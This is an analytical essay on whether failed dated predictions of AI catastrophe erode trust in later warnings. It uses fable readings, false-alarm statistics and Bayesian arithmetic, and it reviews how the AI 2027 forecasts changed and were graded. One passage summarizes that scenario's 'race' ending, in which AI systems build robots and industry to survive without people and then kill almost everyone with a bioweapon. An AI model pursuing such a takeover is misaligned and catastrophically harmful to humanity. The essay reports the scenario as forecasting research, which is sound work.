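# The cry-wolf effect and dated predictions of AI catastrophe

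## The argument that failed dates cost trust

The cry-wolf effect occurs when false alarms make people trust later warnings less or respond to them less. The name comes from Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy, and for decades the people most worried about the effect were those who issue warnings of storms, fires and earthquakes. More recently the worry has spread to artificial intelligence. Some researchers and campaigners warn that advanced AI could end in disaster, possibly in human extinction, and many of them give specific years. The best-known dated scenario is *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Such warnings usually concern superintelligence, which *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

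The worry is that if someone predicts an AI catastrophe by a certain year and it doesn't happen, people will ignore later warnings, whether from the same person or someone else. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry's promises, thinks this could happen with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that the loudest "doomers" have oversold today's systems, and that the public may have stopped listening by the time true AGI arrives. People who share the doomers' fears have the same concern, and arguably more reason for it, because they believe the danger is real.

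### The boy who lied and the boy who did not

In the familiar version of the fable, such as Infoplease's *The Shepherd's Boy and the Wolf*, the boy repeatedly shouts "Wolf!" for fun and laughs at the villagers when they come running. When a wolf does come, the villagers ignore him, and the wolf kills the sheep. The moral is that nobody believes liars, even when they tell the truth.

Brenda Mackie, who wrote her doctoral thesis on bushfire warnings in Australia, describes another reading, in which the boy is honest. In *Warning Fatigue* (Mackie, 2013), he sees a real wolf creeping towards the flock and calls for help, but the villagers make so much noise on their way that the wolf runs off before they see it. After several rounds of this, they conclude that there never was a wolf and stay at home. *Crying Wolf* (Mackie, 2011) presents this as the original tale and the prankster as a later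 distortion. The moral of the Greek version counts against that history, because it too is about liars. But the version with the honest boy is useful however old it is, since people now use "crying wolf" for almost anyone who was openly alarmed about something that turned out fine.

The two boys deserve different kinds of blame. The prankster is at fault for shouting, even if a wolf happens to turn up that afternoon. Whether an honest watcher is at fault depends on what he could see when he shouted. If he had good reason to suspect a wolf, he was right to shout, and blaming him because no wolf came is outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how things turned out instead of by what the person knew at the time. Mackie quotes the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman, who compares a well-made warning to fire insurance, which nobody considers a mistake just because the house did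 not burn down.

A third watcher, between these two, believes what he shouts but shouts it with more certainty than the evidence supports. He is overconfident, which is a real fault but a different one from lying.

Critics of AI warnings disagree about whether the people giving them are sincere. The writer Ioan Marc Jones, in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), an article for the British campaign Pull the Plug, likens the industry to the lying boy in the fable. He describes its warnings as "criti-hype", exaggerated self-criticism that advertises how powerful the product is. When someone announces a new catastrophe, he wonders whether a stock market flotation will follow. The blogger Alex Wennerberg, in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), takes the warners to be sincere and is puzzled that they have so much trouble persuading anyone of this. Wennerberg blames their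 tone, because they discuss the end of humanity in careful, clinical language, and most people who expected to die soon would not sound like that.

The villagers cannot tell whether the boy lied or made an honest mistake, because either way they hear a shout and find no wolf. An honest warner could therefore lose as much trust as a liar while deserving far less of the blame. The argument about failed dates concerns the trust he will lose, fairly or not.

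### Four outcomes of a warning system

On any given night the boy either shouts or keeps quiet, and a wolf either comes or does not. That gives four possible outcomes.

| | The event happens | The event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No warning** | Miss | Correct silence |

Flood forecasters use the same scheme. *Contingency Table*, a Newcastle University page on flood alarms, lists the four outcomes (with "correct negative" for correct silence) and notes that a perfect system would produce only hits and correct negatives. Real systems also produce misses and false alarms, and reducing one tends to increase the other. A watcher who waits until he clearly sees a wolf will raise fewer false alarms than one who shouts at every rustle in the grass, but he will lose more sheep.

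A false alarm, then, is a warning that the event does not follow in the stated time and place, whether or not the warning was justified. The false alarm ratio is the share of all warnings that turn out to be false alarms:

false alarm ratio = false alarms / (hits + false alarms)

If the boy raises two false alarms and one true one, his false alarm ratio is two thirds. The ratio does not count the nights when he rightly stayed silent. Someone who warns of human extinction is in a worse position, because nobody would be left to record that the warning was right. The public record of extinction warnings can therefore contain only false alarms. Any credit has to come from lesser predictions along the way, such as what AI systems will be able to do.

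By this definition, a warning of a disaster in 2027 is a false alarm if the disaster comes in 2031, though few people who lived through it would think the warning foolish. Mackie describes a 2007 scale by Barnes and colleagues that replaces the yes-or-no verdict with degrees, based on whether the event was as forecast, milder or more severe. A similar scale could be made for lateness.

A high false alarm ratio can be sensible. In the standard model that meteorologists use, a precaution costs C and an unprotected disaster costs L, and the precaution is worth taking whenever the probability of disaster is greater than C/L. If the precaution costs a hundredth of what the disaster would, it is worth acting on a 2 percent chance, even though about 98 of every 100 warnings given at that level will be false alarms. But people have to keep acting on the warnings. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*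 (Roulston and Smith, 2004) alters the standard model so that the share of people who comply depends on the false alarm rate. A forecaster must then consider how false alarms affect compliance, as well as the two costs, when deciding how probable an event must be to merit a warning. The model assumes the cry-wolf effect, and whether real audiences behave that way has to be tested separately.

### Distrust, fatigue and fear

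The research term goes back to the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, whose *Cry Wolf* (1984) devotes a chapter to what he called the "false alarm effect" and several more to the conditions that might strengthen or weaken it. One of his historical examples, repeated by Mackie, is that Alexander the Great marched his cavalry noisily back and forth until his opponent Porus stopped reacting. In the laboratory, according to Mackie, Breznitz threatened volunteers with an intense electric shock, let them watch a clock as the moment approached, and then called the shock off. He used heart rate and skin conductance to measure their fear, but a person whose heart beats more slowly at the next threat does not necessarily think less of whoever issued it.

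The argument about predicted dates for AI catastrophe is mainly about credibility, meaning how competent and honest an audience thinks a warner is. After a failed date, listeners might decide that the warner does not understand the subject, or that he never believed his own prediction.

Warnings can also lose their effect through warning fatigue, a fall in attention or response caused by many or prolonged warnings, even accurate ones. Mackie points out that writers on disasters often treat this as the same thing as the cry-wolf effect. She uses "cry wolf" for what the public thinks the authorities are doing, and "warning fatigue" for the cumulative result. For judging dates, it is more useful to separate the two by cause. People can tire of warnings that all come true, while a single false alarm may reduce trust in a warner long before anyone is tired of hearing from him.

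Fear can also make people turn away from a warning, if the threat is terrible enough and there seems to be nothing they can do about it. In that case the warner may not have lost any credibility, and people avoid the subject because they believe him.

Imagine three people who ignore the same AI warning in 2032. Anna remembers an earlier warning that predicted a catastrophe in 2029, which didn't happen. Ben doesn't recall any particular failed prediction, but he has heard about AI and extinction every week for years and has stopped paying attention. Carla thinks the warning is probably right, but she feels helpless and avoids the news. Only Anna's reaction is the cry-wolf effect. Leaving the year out of the earlier warning might have kept her attention, but it wouldn't have helped Ben, who needed fewer messages, or Carla, who needed something she could do.

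### The argument, premise by premise

The case against naming years can be set out as follows:

1. People hear AI warnings as claims that disaster will come by a named year.
2. That year will pass without disaster.
3. People will then trust the warner less.
4. People who trust less respond less to later warnings, including other people's.

Therefore, warners should not name years.

Premise 1 is about what people hear, which may not be what the warner wrote. Wennerberg quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who saw a "maybe 20%" chance that AI will prevent people from living normally within a year, because they are dead or for another reason. People repeating the remark could easily leave out the "maybe 20%". Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, summarizes that scenario as AGI arriving in 2027 and killing everyone soon afterwards, and people are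 more likely to repeat a summary like that than a probability distribution. Researchers could test this premise by comparing what warners said with what members of the public believe they said.

A person can accept premise 2 and still believe the danger is real. Someone who gives disaster a 20 percent chance of arriving by a certain year should think there is an 80 percent chance that the year will pass without one, so people who sincerely warn of disaster can accept premise 2 as the most likely outcome. As of December 2026, the best-known dates for superintelligence have not yet passed, so the premise is still a forecast for those dates. The relevant evidence is how earlier dated predictions turned out, together with current forecasts for the dates still to come.

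Premise 3 could be true for at least two reasons. Listeners may think less of a forecaster with a poor record. They may also feel foolish. Breznitz observed that people who respond to a false alarm can feel that they have lost face and that their preparations were wasted. But people may also pay little attention to the exact date. If AI looks more powerful and more alarming in the named year than it did when the forecaster gave the warning, they may think he was roughly right and a little early. Low trust would not prove the premise either, because it can have other causes. Jones distrusts the companies' motives, and the tone that bothers Wennerberg would bother him before any deadline had passed. The best evidence would be measurements of trust before and after a prediction fails, alongside a comparison group whose forecaster was right or gave no date.

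Premise 4 contains two claims. One is that distrust changes what people do, but it does not always. A householder may think the weather service is hopeless and still leave when it warns of a hurricane, because the trouble of leaving is small compared with drowning. People who warn about AI usually want a slower response, such as support for a law, so findings about evacuation may not fully apply to their warnings.

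The other claim is that distrust spreads from one warner to the next. Jones shows how this could happen. He lists warnings from researchers at the AI company Anthropic alongside Bill Gates's promise in 2004 that spam would be gone within two years, Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse, and Elon Musk's prediction of a man on Mars. Gates's error about spam is no guide to what an AI researcher knows about AI. But if much of the public judges everyone in technology together, as Jones does, one person's careless date reduces trust in all of them, including those who never named a year. If people judge each forecaster separately, the careless one mostly harms himself. The relevant evidence is whether people who have lived through false alarms act less on the next warning, and whether they also do so when it comes from a different source.

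Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the lost trust does more harm than the dates do good. Naming a year can make people pay attention. It also gives people a time frame for preparing and lets outsiders check the warner's judgment. A warner who never states a time can never raise a false alarm in the strict sense, but his listeners have no deadline by which to conclude that he was wrong.

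## What a dated prediction claims, and what its failure should cost

A forecaster who names a year may mean several things by it. "Superintelligence by 2027" could be a flat assertion, a best guess at the most likely single year, or the point at which the forecaster thinks the probability reaches 50%. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, how much trust the forecaster should lose depends on which of these he meant. People may lose more trust in him than that, especially if they are prone to outcome bias, but nobody can tell whether they have overreacted without some idea of how much loss is fair.

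### Five ways to name a year

| Form of the claim | Example | What an uneventful 2027 shows |
|---|---|---|
| Flat claim | "It will happen by the end of 2027." | The claim was false. |
| Modal year | "2027 is the likeliest single year." | Usually little, because the likeliest year may still be unlikely. |
| Median date | "There is a 50% chance by the end of 2027." | The forecaster lost what he had called a coin toss. |
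| Probability by a date | "There is a 10% chance by the end of 2027." | At 10%, he expected a quiet year, and it counts only slightly against him. |
| Scenario set in a year | A story in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 | That story did not happen, though parts of it may have. |

The modal year and the median date are easy to confuse. The modal year is the single year a forecaster thinks most likely, and the median date is the date by which he gives the event a 50 percent chance of having happened. For example, a forecaster might give an event a 5 percent chance of happening in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 13 percent in 2029, 11 percent in 2030 and 9 percent in 2031, with the other 47 percent spread over later years and "never". His modal year is 2028, but his median falls in 2031. He gives the event only a 20 percent chance of happening by the end of 2028, so he expects that year to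 end without it. The median often comes later than the mode in forecasts like this, because an event can't happen before today but can take a very long time to happen.

While the team was working on *AI 2027*, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median from 2027 to 2028, according to the launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*. The team left the story in 2027 because that was still his modal year and because changing it would have been annoying. After newspapers confused his median with his modal year, the AI Futures Project explained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that it had never been confident of AGI in 2027.

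A scenario also comes true only if all of its many parts do. Eli Lifland, another co-author, says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague statements are more likely to be right, but a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to think about, even if that story is unlikely. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a chance of about 11 percent. A quiet year therefore reveals little about the scenario as a whole, and it is more useful to count how many of the steps happened on time.

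### What a quiet year should cost

Bayes' rule is the standard way of working out how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. Evidence favors whichever hypothesis made it more likely. Suppose a listener gives even odds that a warner is either reliable, meaning that his probabilities are accurate, or an alarmist whose danger is unreal. If he is an alarmist, a quiet year was certain. If he is reliable and gave disaster a probability of p, a quiet year had a probability of 1 − p. After a quiet year, the listener's belief that he is reliable should be:

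(1 − p) / (2 − p)

Suppose 100 reliable warners and 100 alarmists each give a 90 percent chance that a different disaster will happen within the year. About 90 of the reliable warners will see their disaster happen. If none of the alarmists do, that leaves about 110 people whose disaster did not happen, and only about 10 of them, or 9 percent, are reliable.

| Chance of disaster that the warner gave | Belief that he is reliable after a quiet year (50% before) |
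|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 95% | 5% |
| 100% | 0% |

A warner who gave a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within a year should lose almost no credibility if the year passes without one, while a warner who gave 90 percent should lose most of it. But listeners can only judge the prediction they remember. If a warner starts with 50 percent credibility and predicts a 20 percent chance, his credibility should fall to 44 percent after a year without catastrophe. If a listener remembers the prediction as "they said we'd all be dead by now", which is closer to 95 percent, it falls to about 5 percent. The uneventful year accounts for 6 points of that loss, and the listener's faulty memory accounts for about 40.

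The calculation leaves out the possibility that the warner is right about the danger but wrong about the timing. Suppose the listener starts with equal belief in three options: the warner is right about both, the danger is real but will come later, or there is no danger. The warner gives a 90 percent chance of catastrophe this year, and the year passes without one. Belief that he was right about both should fall from 33 percent to 5 percent, but belief that the danger is real should fall only from 67 percent to 52 percent. On these numbers, the failed date is strong evidence that he is bad at timing but fairly weak evidence that there is no danger.

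A commenter on *how much should the ideal person cry wolf*, an essay by Katja Grace, who researches AI forecasting, suggests that warners should keep their dates vague, because people will believe you for longer if your predictions are hard to prove wrong. Another replies that anyone whose claims are all vague starts out as a useless predictor and stays one. Bayes' rule supports the reply. If a quiet year is equally likely whether or not the warner is reliable, it leaves a 50 percent belief in his reliability unchanged.

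### Why an honest date can recede

Suppose the hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster in a given year if it has not happened yet, is 10 percent. The chance of avoiding disaster is 90 percent over one year and 81 percent over two, and it falls to 50 percent after about 6.6 years. A forecaster who believes this at the start of 2027 will put his median date for disaster in the middle of 2033. If nothing has happened by the start of 2032, his median is still 6.6 years away, in the middle of 2038. He has moved his date back by five years without changing his mind about the hazard rate.

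A forecaster might believe that each year carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if none has happened yet. The catastrophe then has a 10 percent chance of happening in the first year, 9 percent in the second, because the first year must pass without it, and about 8 percent in the third. The most likely single year is therefore always the next one, and the forecaster could honestly announce every January that catastrophe is more likely that year than in any later year.

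A cult leader who postpones the apocalypse each time it fails to arrive could produce the same series of dates. One difference is that the honest forecaster can state his hazard rate in advance, so anyone can check that five quiet years moved his median date by five years and not by ten. He also has to accept that quiet years count against him. If his hazard rate is 10 percent a year, five quiet years should reduce a listener's belief in him from 50 percent to 37 percent. After 22 quiet years it should be about 9 percent, the same as after a single failed prediction made with 90 percent confidence. If he says the quiet years don't matter because he expected them, he is making an excuse.

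He should doubt himself too, since hardly anyone knows a hazard rate exactly. Say he began by thinking the rate was equally likely to be 10 percent or 1 percent a year. After ten quiet years he should put only 28 percent on the higher figure, and his estimate for the following year should have fallen from 5.5 percent to 3.5 percent. If he still gives the original estimate, he needs to point to other evidence that the danger has grown. For AI there might well be some, because the systems keep getting more capable and the hazard could rise with them.

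A date that sometimes moves closer is also a good sign. In Lifland's reconstruction for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022, then out to December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's own moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then out to 2035. Someone who only wanted to dodge deadlines would have had no reason to bring them closer by decades. The explanations for the changes are less complete. Lifland attributes one change to badly underestimating AI's progress on two tests, MATH and MMLU, and another partly to corrections in the group's model. He has forgotten exactly why he made two others, though he thinks one of them came partly from spending time with people who expected AGI sooner.

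### How many false alarms a danger is worth

A warning can be worth giving even if it will probably damage the warner's reputation. Under the cost-loss rule, a precaution that costs a hundredth as much as the disaster is worth taking when the chance of disaster is above 1 percent, so up to 99 false alarms for every correct one can be worthwhile. Grace bases her essay on this calculation and objects that people now treat even one unfulfilled alarm as shameful. She recalls people asking her whether anyone in AI safety had "cried wolf" about some earlier GPT model. She wasn't aware of anyone who had, and probably hurried to say so. She now thinks this kind of answer makes things worse, because it implies that a single early warning would have been a disgrace.

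Kat Woods tells a similar story in *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*. A boy shouts that there is a 5 percent chance of a wolf. The villagers run out, find nothing and call him an alarmist. The next day only some of them come. On the third day nobody comes, and a wolf eats them all. Woods concludes that we should expect many false alarms before a catastrophe, and that false alarms are not strong evidence against an unlikely catastrophe.

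She is right about the third day. Suppose the villagers began with even odds that the boy was reliable, and that responding to an alarm does them a hundredth of the harm a wolf would. After two alarms that each claimed a 5 percent chance of a wolf, and no wolf, they should still give a 47 percent chance that he is reliable. The chance of a wolf on the third day is then 47 percent of 5 percent, or about 2.4 percent, so they should respond. But the parable ends after too few alarms to justify ignoring him. If he were reliable, there would be a 76 percent chance of at least one wolf in 28 such alarms. If none has appeared by then, the chance that he is reliable falls to 19 percent and the chance of a wolf to just under 1 percent, so the villagers can reasonably ignore the next alarm. A commenter on the parable compares a boy who shouts at every 5 percent chance to a car alarm, which everyone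 ignores because it goes off so easily.

The villagers may also have different stakes from the boy. A commenter on *how much should the ideal person cry wolf* observes that a wolf might harm the boy 100 times as much as a false alarm, but harm his neighbors only 10 times as much. His twentieth false alarm could still be worthwhile for him even though responding no longer makes sense for them. People who disagree about whether an AI warning was justified may likewise agree about the probability of catastrophe but disagree about how much they would lose from a precaution such as slower development.

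So far each false alarm has cost only the wasted precaution. If it also makes people less likely to respond next time, the warner should include that. Call the precaution C, the disaster L and the future loss of credibility D. A warning costs C whatever happens, plus D if there is no disaster. Silence costs L if the disaster comes. Warning is the better choice when the probability of disaster is higher than:

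(C + D) / (L + D)

With C at 1, L at 100 and D at 10, the threshold is 11/110, or 10 percent, ten times as high as before. The warner can justify at most nine false alarms per hit, instead of 99. If D were as large as L, he would have to wait until the chance of disaster was just over 50 percent.

This is only an illustration, and the 10 is invented. D should be smaller when listeners understand that the warner said "10 percent" and larger when they think he was certain. The formula also leaves out the credibility he would lose by staying silent before a real disaster. Including that loss would lower the threshold.

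Roulston and Smith also find that intolerance of false alarms can justify a higher threshold, although in their model false alarms reduce compliance instead of carrying a fixed cost. They begin with the fable, supposing that six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 to save three sheep worth $200 each. The boy should then shout when the chance of a wolf is 10 percent, and as many as 90 percent of his alarms could be false. The villagers apparently gave up on him when about 67 percent were false. Suppose instead that precautions are very cheap and the share of villagers who respond equals the warning threshold, so that a boy who shouts at 60 percent gets 60 percent of the village. The best threshold is then about 58 percent. With a more tolerant audience and a precaution that costs a hundredth of the loss, the best threshold is about 30 percent, and using that instead of 1 percent can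 cut average costs by more than half.

The benefit shrinks to less than 5 percent when confident forecasts are rare and the audience is very intolerant of false alarms. Such people respond only to near certainty, which the forecaster can seldom offer. Anyone warning about an unprecedented catastrophe is arguably in this position and would gain little by holding back. Roulston and Smith advise forecasters to give only probabilities and leave the decision to the people who use them, which is sound advice as long as the probability reaches the listener.

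### Warnings that nobody could see come true

Apocalyptic forecasts are "observed only in their failure", as Rode and Fischbeck put it in *Apocalypse now?* (2021), a review of forecasts about climate catastrophe. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post from the blog Cold Button Issues, takes this further. Ryan Briggs had pointed out that people have often predicted the end of the world and, as far as we know, have always been wrong. The post replies that we could only be here to notice if they had been wrong, so for all we know, doomsday preachers may be very good at forecasting.

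Researchers had already made a more formal version of this argument about natural disasters. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, pointed out that observers can only find that their own species has survived so far. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, give an example. Suppose a supervolcano has a 50 percent chance of erupting in a given million years, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving an eruption. Among the possible histories that still have people in them, only one in 11 includes an eruption. Survivors judging from their own past would therefore tend to underestimate the chance of an eruption by a factor of 5.5. The paper concludes that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for disasters that nobody survives.

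The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. He explains that one in 11 is what survivors should expect to find if they already know that the true chance is 50 percent. Real survivors, however, know what they found and want to estimate the chance. If deadly eruptions were common, life would probably have ended long ago, so its long survival is evidence that they are rare. This evidence cancels out the bias that worried Ćirković and colleagues.

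Thomas imagines a Martian who has studied Earth's history. She could have observed the end of life on Earth if it had happened, so she would take Earth's survival as a sign that it is fairly safe. People on Earth have the same facts, and Thomas argues that they should reach the same conclusion.

In the comments on *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose 2024), a forum post named after the paper, Trammell worked through a small example. If the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 50 percent or 10 percent, surviving one year should lower the chance that it is 50 percent to about 36 percent. Trammell compares this to a place where it has never rained. Zero is probably an underestimate of the chance of rain there, but you should still lower your estimate as the dry spell goes on. Lukas Finnveden replied that the answer can be about 39 percent if there are two planets and you reason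 as though you were picked at random from everyone who ever exists. He doubts that this way of reasoning is right and that any such effect is large.

If Thomas is right, the penalties above apply to extinction too. A quiet year after a 90 percent forecast of human extinction should reduce belief in the warner from 50 percent to 9 percent, just as it would if he had forecast a flood. The argument about survivors does show that an unbroken record of failed extinction forecasts is unimpressive in itself, because survivors could not have seen any other. How far the record discredits the forecasters depends on how confident they were. If 100 reliable people had each given a separate danger a 90 percent chance of ending the world, humanity would have had practically no chance of surviving them all, so its survival would discredit them as a group. If each had said 1 percent, humanity would have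 had a 37 percent chance, and its survival would count little against them.

Even then, holding those failures against someone who is warning about something else is a further step. *The doomers were right* summarizes a popular version of this step: people once feared that television would destroy reading and that coffee shops would destroy the social order, but the world has thrived, so we should be very wary of anyone who wants to stop a new technology. According to the post, the AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI doom to fears about coffee.

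In his essay *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2024), the blogger Scott Alexander tries to make sense of the comparison between AI warnings and past false alarms, and mostly fails. One false alarm proves only that false alarms happen, which everybody knew. People also worried too little about tobacco and leaded gasoline. To justify presuming that a new alarm is false, someone would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander thinks this may be impossible. He adds that an example is very weak evidence if the speaker went looking for it. He finds the same weakness in a story he used to like, in which the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. A fair survey of past warnings could still give a rough starting point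 to people who know nothing about AI, but they should give it less weight as they learn about the actual danger.

Defenses of failed warnings can also prove too much. In a later piece for the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), Alexander imagines a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg might not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1000 mg and dies. Alexander concludes that "maybe this thing that will happen eventually will happen now" is not a failed prediction.

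This works for the doctor because each dose is larger than the last and there is good reason to expect that some dose will be harmful. If the patient had taken 100 mg every day for ten years while the doctor went on warning about 100 mg, each safe day would have been evidence against his warning. Someone who thinks the sky is about to fall can also say "eventually, maybe now" after every quiet day, but he has no good reason to expect that it ever will.

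The cost-loss rule is open to the same abuse. A loss a million times as large as the cost of the precaution makes a one-in-a-million chance worth acting on, so anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster can justify any alarm. A warner who relies on the rule should therefore give his listeners evidence for the probability as well as the size of the loss. He should also tell them what would make him lower the probability, such as AI systems failing to gain the abilities he predicted or to cause the smaller accidents he expected first. Grace wants people to collect detailed records of what individuals and movements have predicted and score them. Somebody who warned of a 5 percent risk would then keep most of his credibility after a quiet year, but the record would show how many times he had repeated the warning.

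## Which AI dates have been named, and what has happened to them

People have begun to keep the kind of records that Grace asks for. Most of the dates in them are for AI capabilities, and very few are for disasters. If an AI that can do a researcher's whole job arrived in 2027 as predicted but harmed nobody that year, someone who remembered only the date might count the correct forecast as a false alarm.

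### What the dates are for

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things people may mean by AI "timelines". They include the time until a system has a particular ability, the time until the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and the time until everyone is dead. Two people who both name 2030 may therefore be predicting different things.

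The AI Futures Project mostly forecasts four milestones, all of them abilities.

| Milestone | When AI has reached it |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. |
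| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. |

The AI Futures Project's forecasters use "AGI" to mean TED-AI, but it is easy to confuse one milestone with another. In November 2020 Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance that the point of no return would come by 2030, and the project's history of his views lists this as a median of 2030 for AGI. He may have expected both at about the same time, but AGI is an ability, while the point of no return is a loss of control over the future.

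*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario, places mass deaths in 2030, and only in one of its two endings. In that ending, called "race", AI automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence around the end of that year. As Lifland explains in the AXRP interview, the AI systems then build up enough robots and industry to survive without people before they kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. Humanity survives in the other ending, "slowdown". The scenario therefore predicts no mass deaths in 2027, but it would be running late if AI had not automated coding by the end of that year.

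### How the forecast moved

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he thought events would probably go more slowly.

Both forecasters moved their dates later over the rest of 2025. By November, Kokotajlo's AGI median was "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", and Lifland's was 2035. That month the team added a note to the scenario's website explaining that 2027 had been only the most likely year. In December it released a new model whose forecast for full coding automation was about three to five years later than those of its earlier models.

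Newspapers covered the revised forecast in January 2026. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the date for coding automation had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and that the new forecast put superintelligence in 2034. It also mentioned that the new forecast gave no date for the destruction of humanity, even though the headline described that as delayed.

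The AI Futures Project complained that this coverage compared the project's old modal year with its new medians. Several newspapers had also attributed the default numbers on the project's website to Kokotajlo, but those numbers came from Lifland's assumptions, which give later dates. Measured by medians, Kokotajlo's AGI forecast had moved about two and a half years later since April 2025, and Lifland's about three and a half. The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, and the change was not small. The team admitted that it had not shown its old medians or its new modal year very prominently.

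This is some evidence for premise 1, that people hear AI warnings as claims that disaster will come by a named year. The Irish Examiner's article explained that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team expected it to take longer, but readers had to read past the headline to learn this. We don't know how many did, or what they remembered a month later.

By April 2026 the forecasts were getting earlier rather than later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder more than a year earlier, and Lifland's about a year and a half earlier.

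| Milestone | Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (TED-AI) | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| AGI (TED-AI) | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| AGI (TED-AI) | April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| Automated Coder | January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

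One reason for the April change was a measurement by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR measures software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and finds the longest ones that AI can usually complete. The team had thought this length was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now estimated 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Kokotajlo also decided that an Automated Coder would need to handle tasks that take a person one year, not three, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. An outsider can check the doubling time much more easily than this second change, which is a personal judgment.

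In August the team added a different method, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains with a simple calculation. Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making programmers at AI companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without AI. He thought the gain was doubling every five months and that an Automated Coder would correspond to programmers working 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The date depends heavily on the starting speedup. One METR study found speedups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR suspected these were too low, while Anthropic's employees reported about 4 times. Starting from a speedup of 1.2 would move the date to spring 2029, and starting from 4 would move it to September 2027.

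The team's full model includes more factors than the simple calculation, and Kokotajlo's own median was earlier than that calculation suggests. He gave an 80 percent chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80 percent range was June 2027 to October 2070. The two men differ far more about how late it could arrive than about how soon, and a newspaper that reported only their medians would leave this out.

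The August forecasts also added the condition that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments force a slowdown and 2027 passes without an Automated Coder, the forecast will not have failed. That is reasonable as long as outsiders can see the slowdown. Otherwise, forecasters could blame any delay on a slowdown, and nobody could test their dates.

### How fast the scenario is coming true

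When a scenario has many dated steps, people can check it before the last date arrives. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from the autumn of 2025, found that the predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September and judged progress to be only about a month behind. But the scenario had come out in April, so about five months of predicted progress had taken six. At that rate, a prediction for the end of 2027 would come true more than six months late.

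Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) published the first full grading, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in February 2026. They gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 100 percent means on schedule and 50 percent means that change is coming half as fast as in the AI 2027 story. They estimated the overall pace at roughly 65 percent. In the story, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace, this would happen about 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected a later start, in mid-2028, because they thought AI companies' computing power and staff would grow more slowly.

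Results for individual predictions varied widely. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs, rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. METR's measure of task length was just ahead of schedule compared with the path implied by the team's model, but at 66 percent of schedule compared with the team's published graph, which contained an error. It seems fair to hold forecasters to the graph they published, at least when deciding how much trust they should lose.

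The team averaged the results by category. Counting every prediction equally would have given a higher figure, 75 percent, but they thought this was a worse guide. A more serious objection, published at Second Thoughts, was that the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and by the team's own estimate that speedup was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted. The overall figure came more from measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction. The team replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's forecast, but this does not address the shortfall in research speedup.

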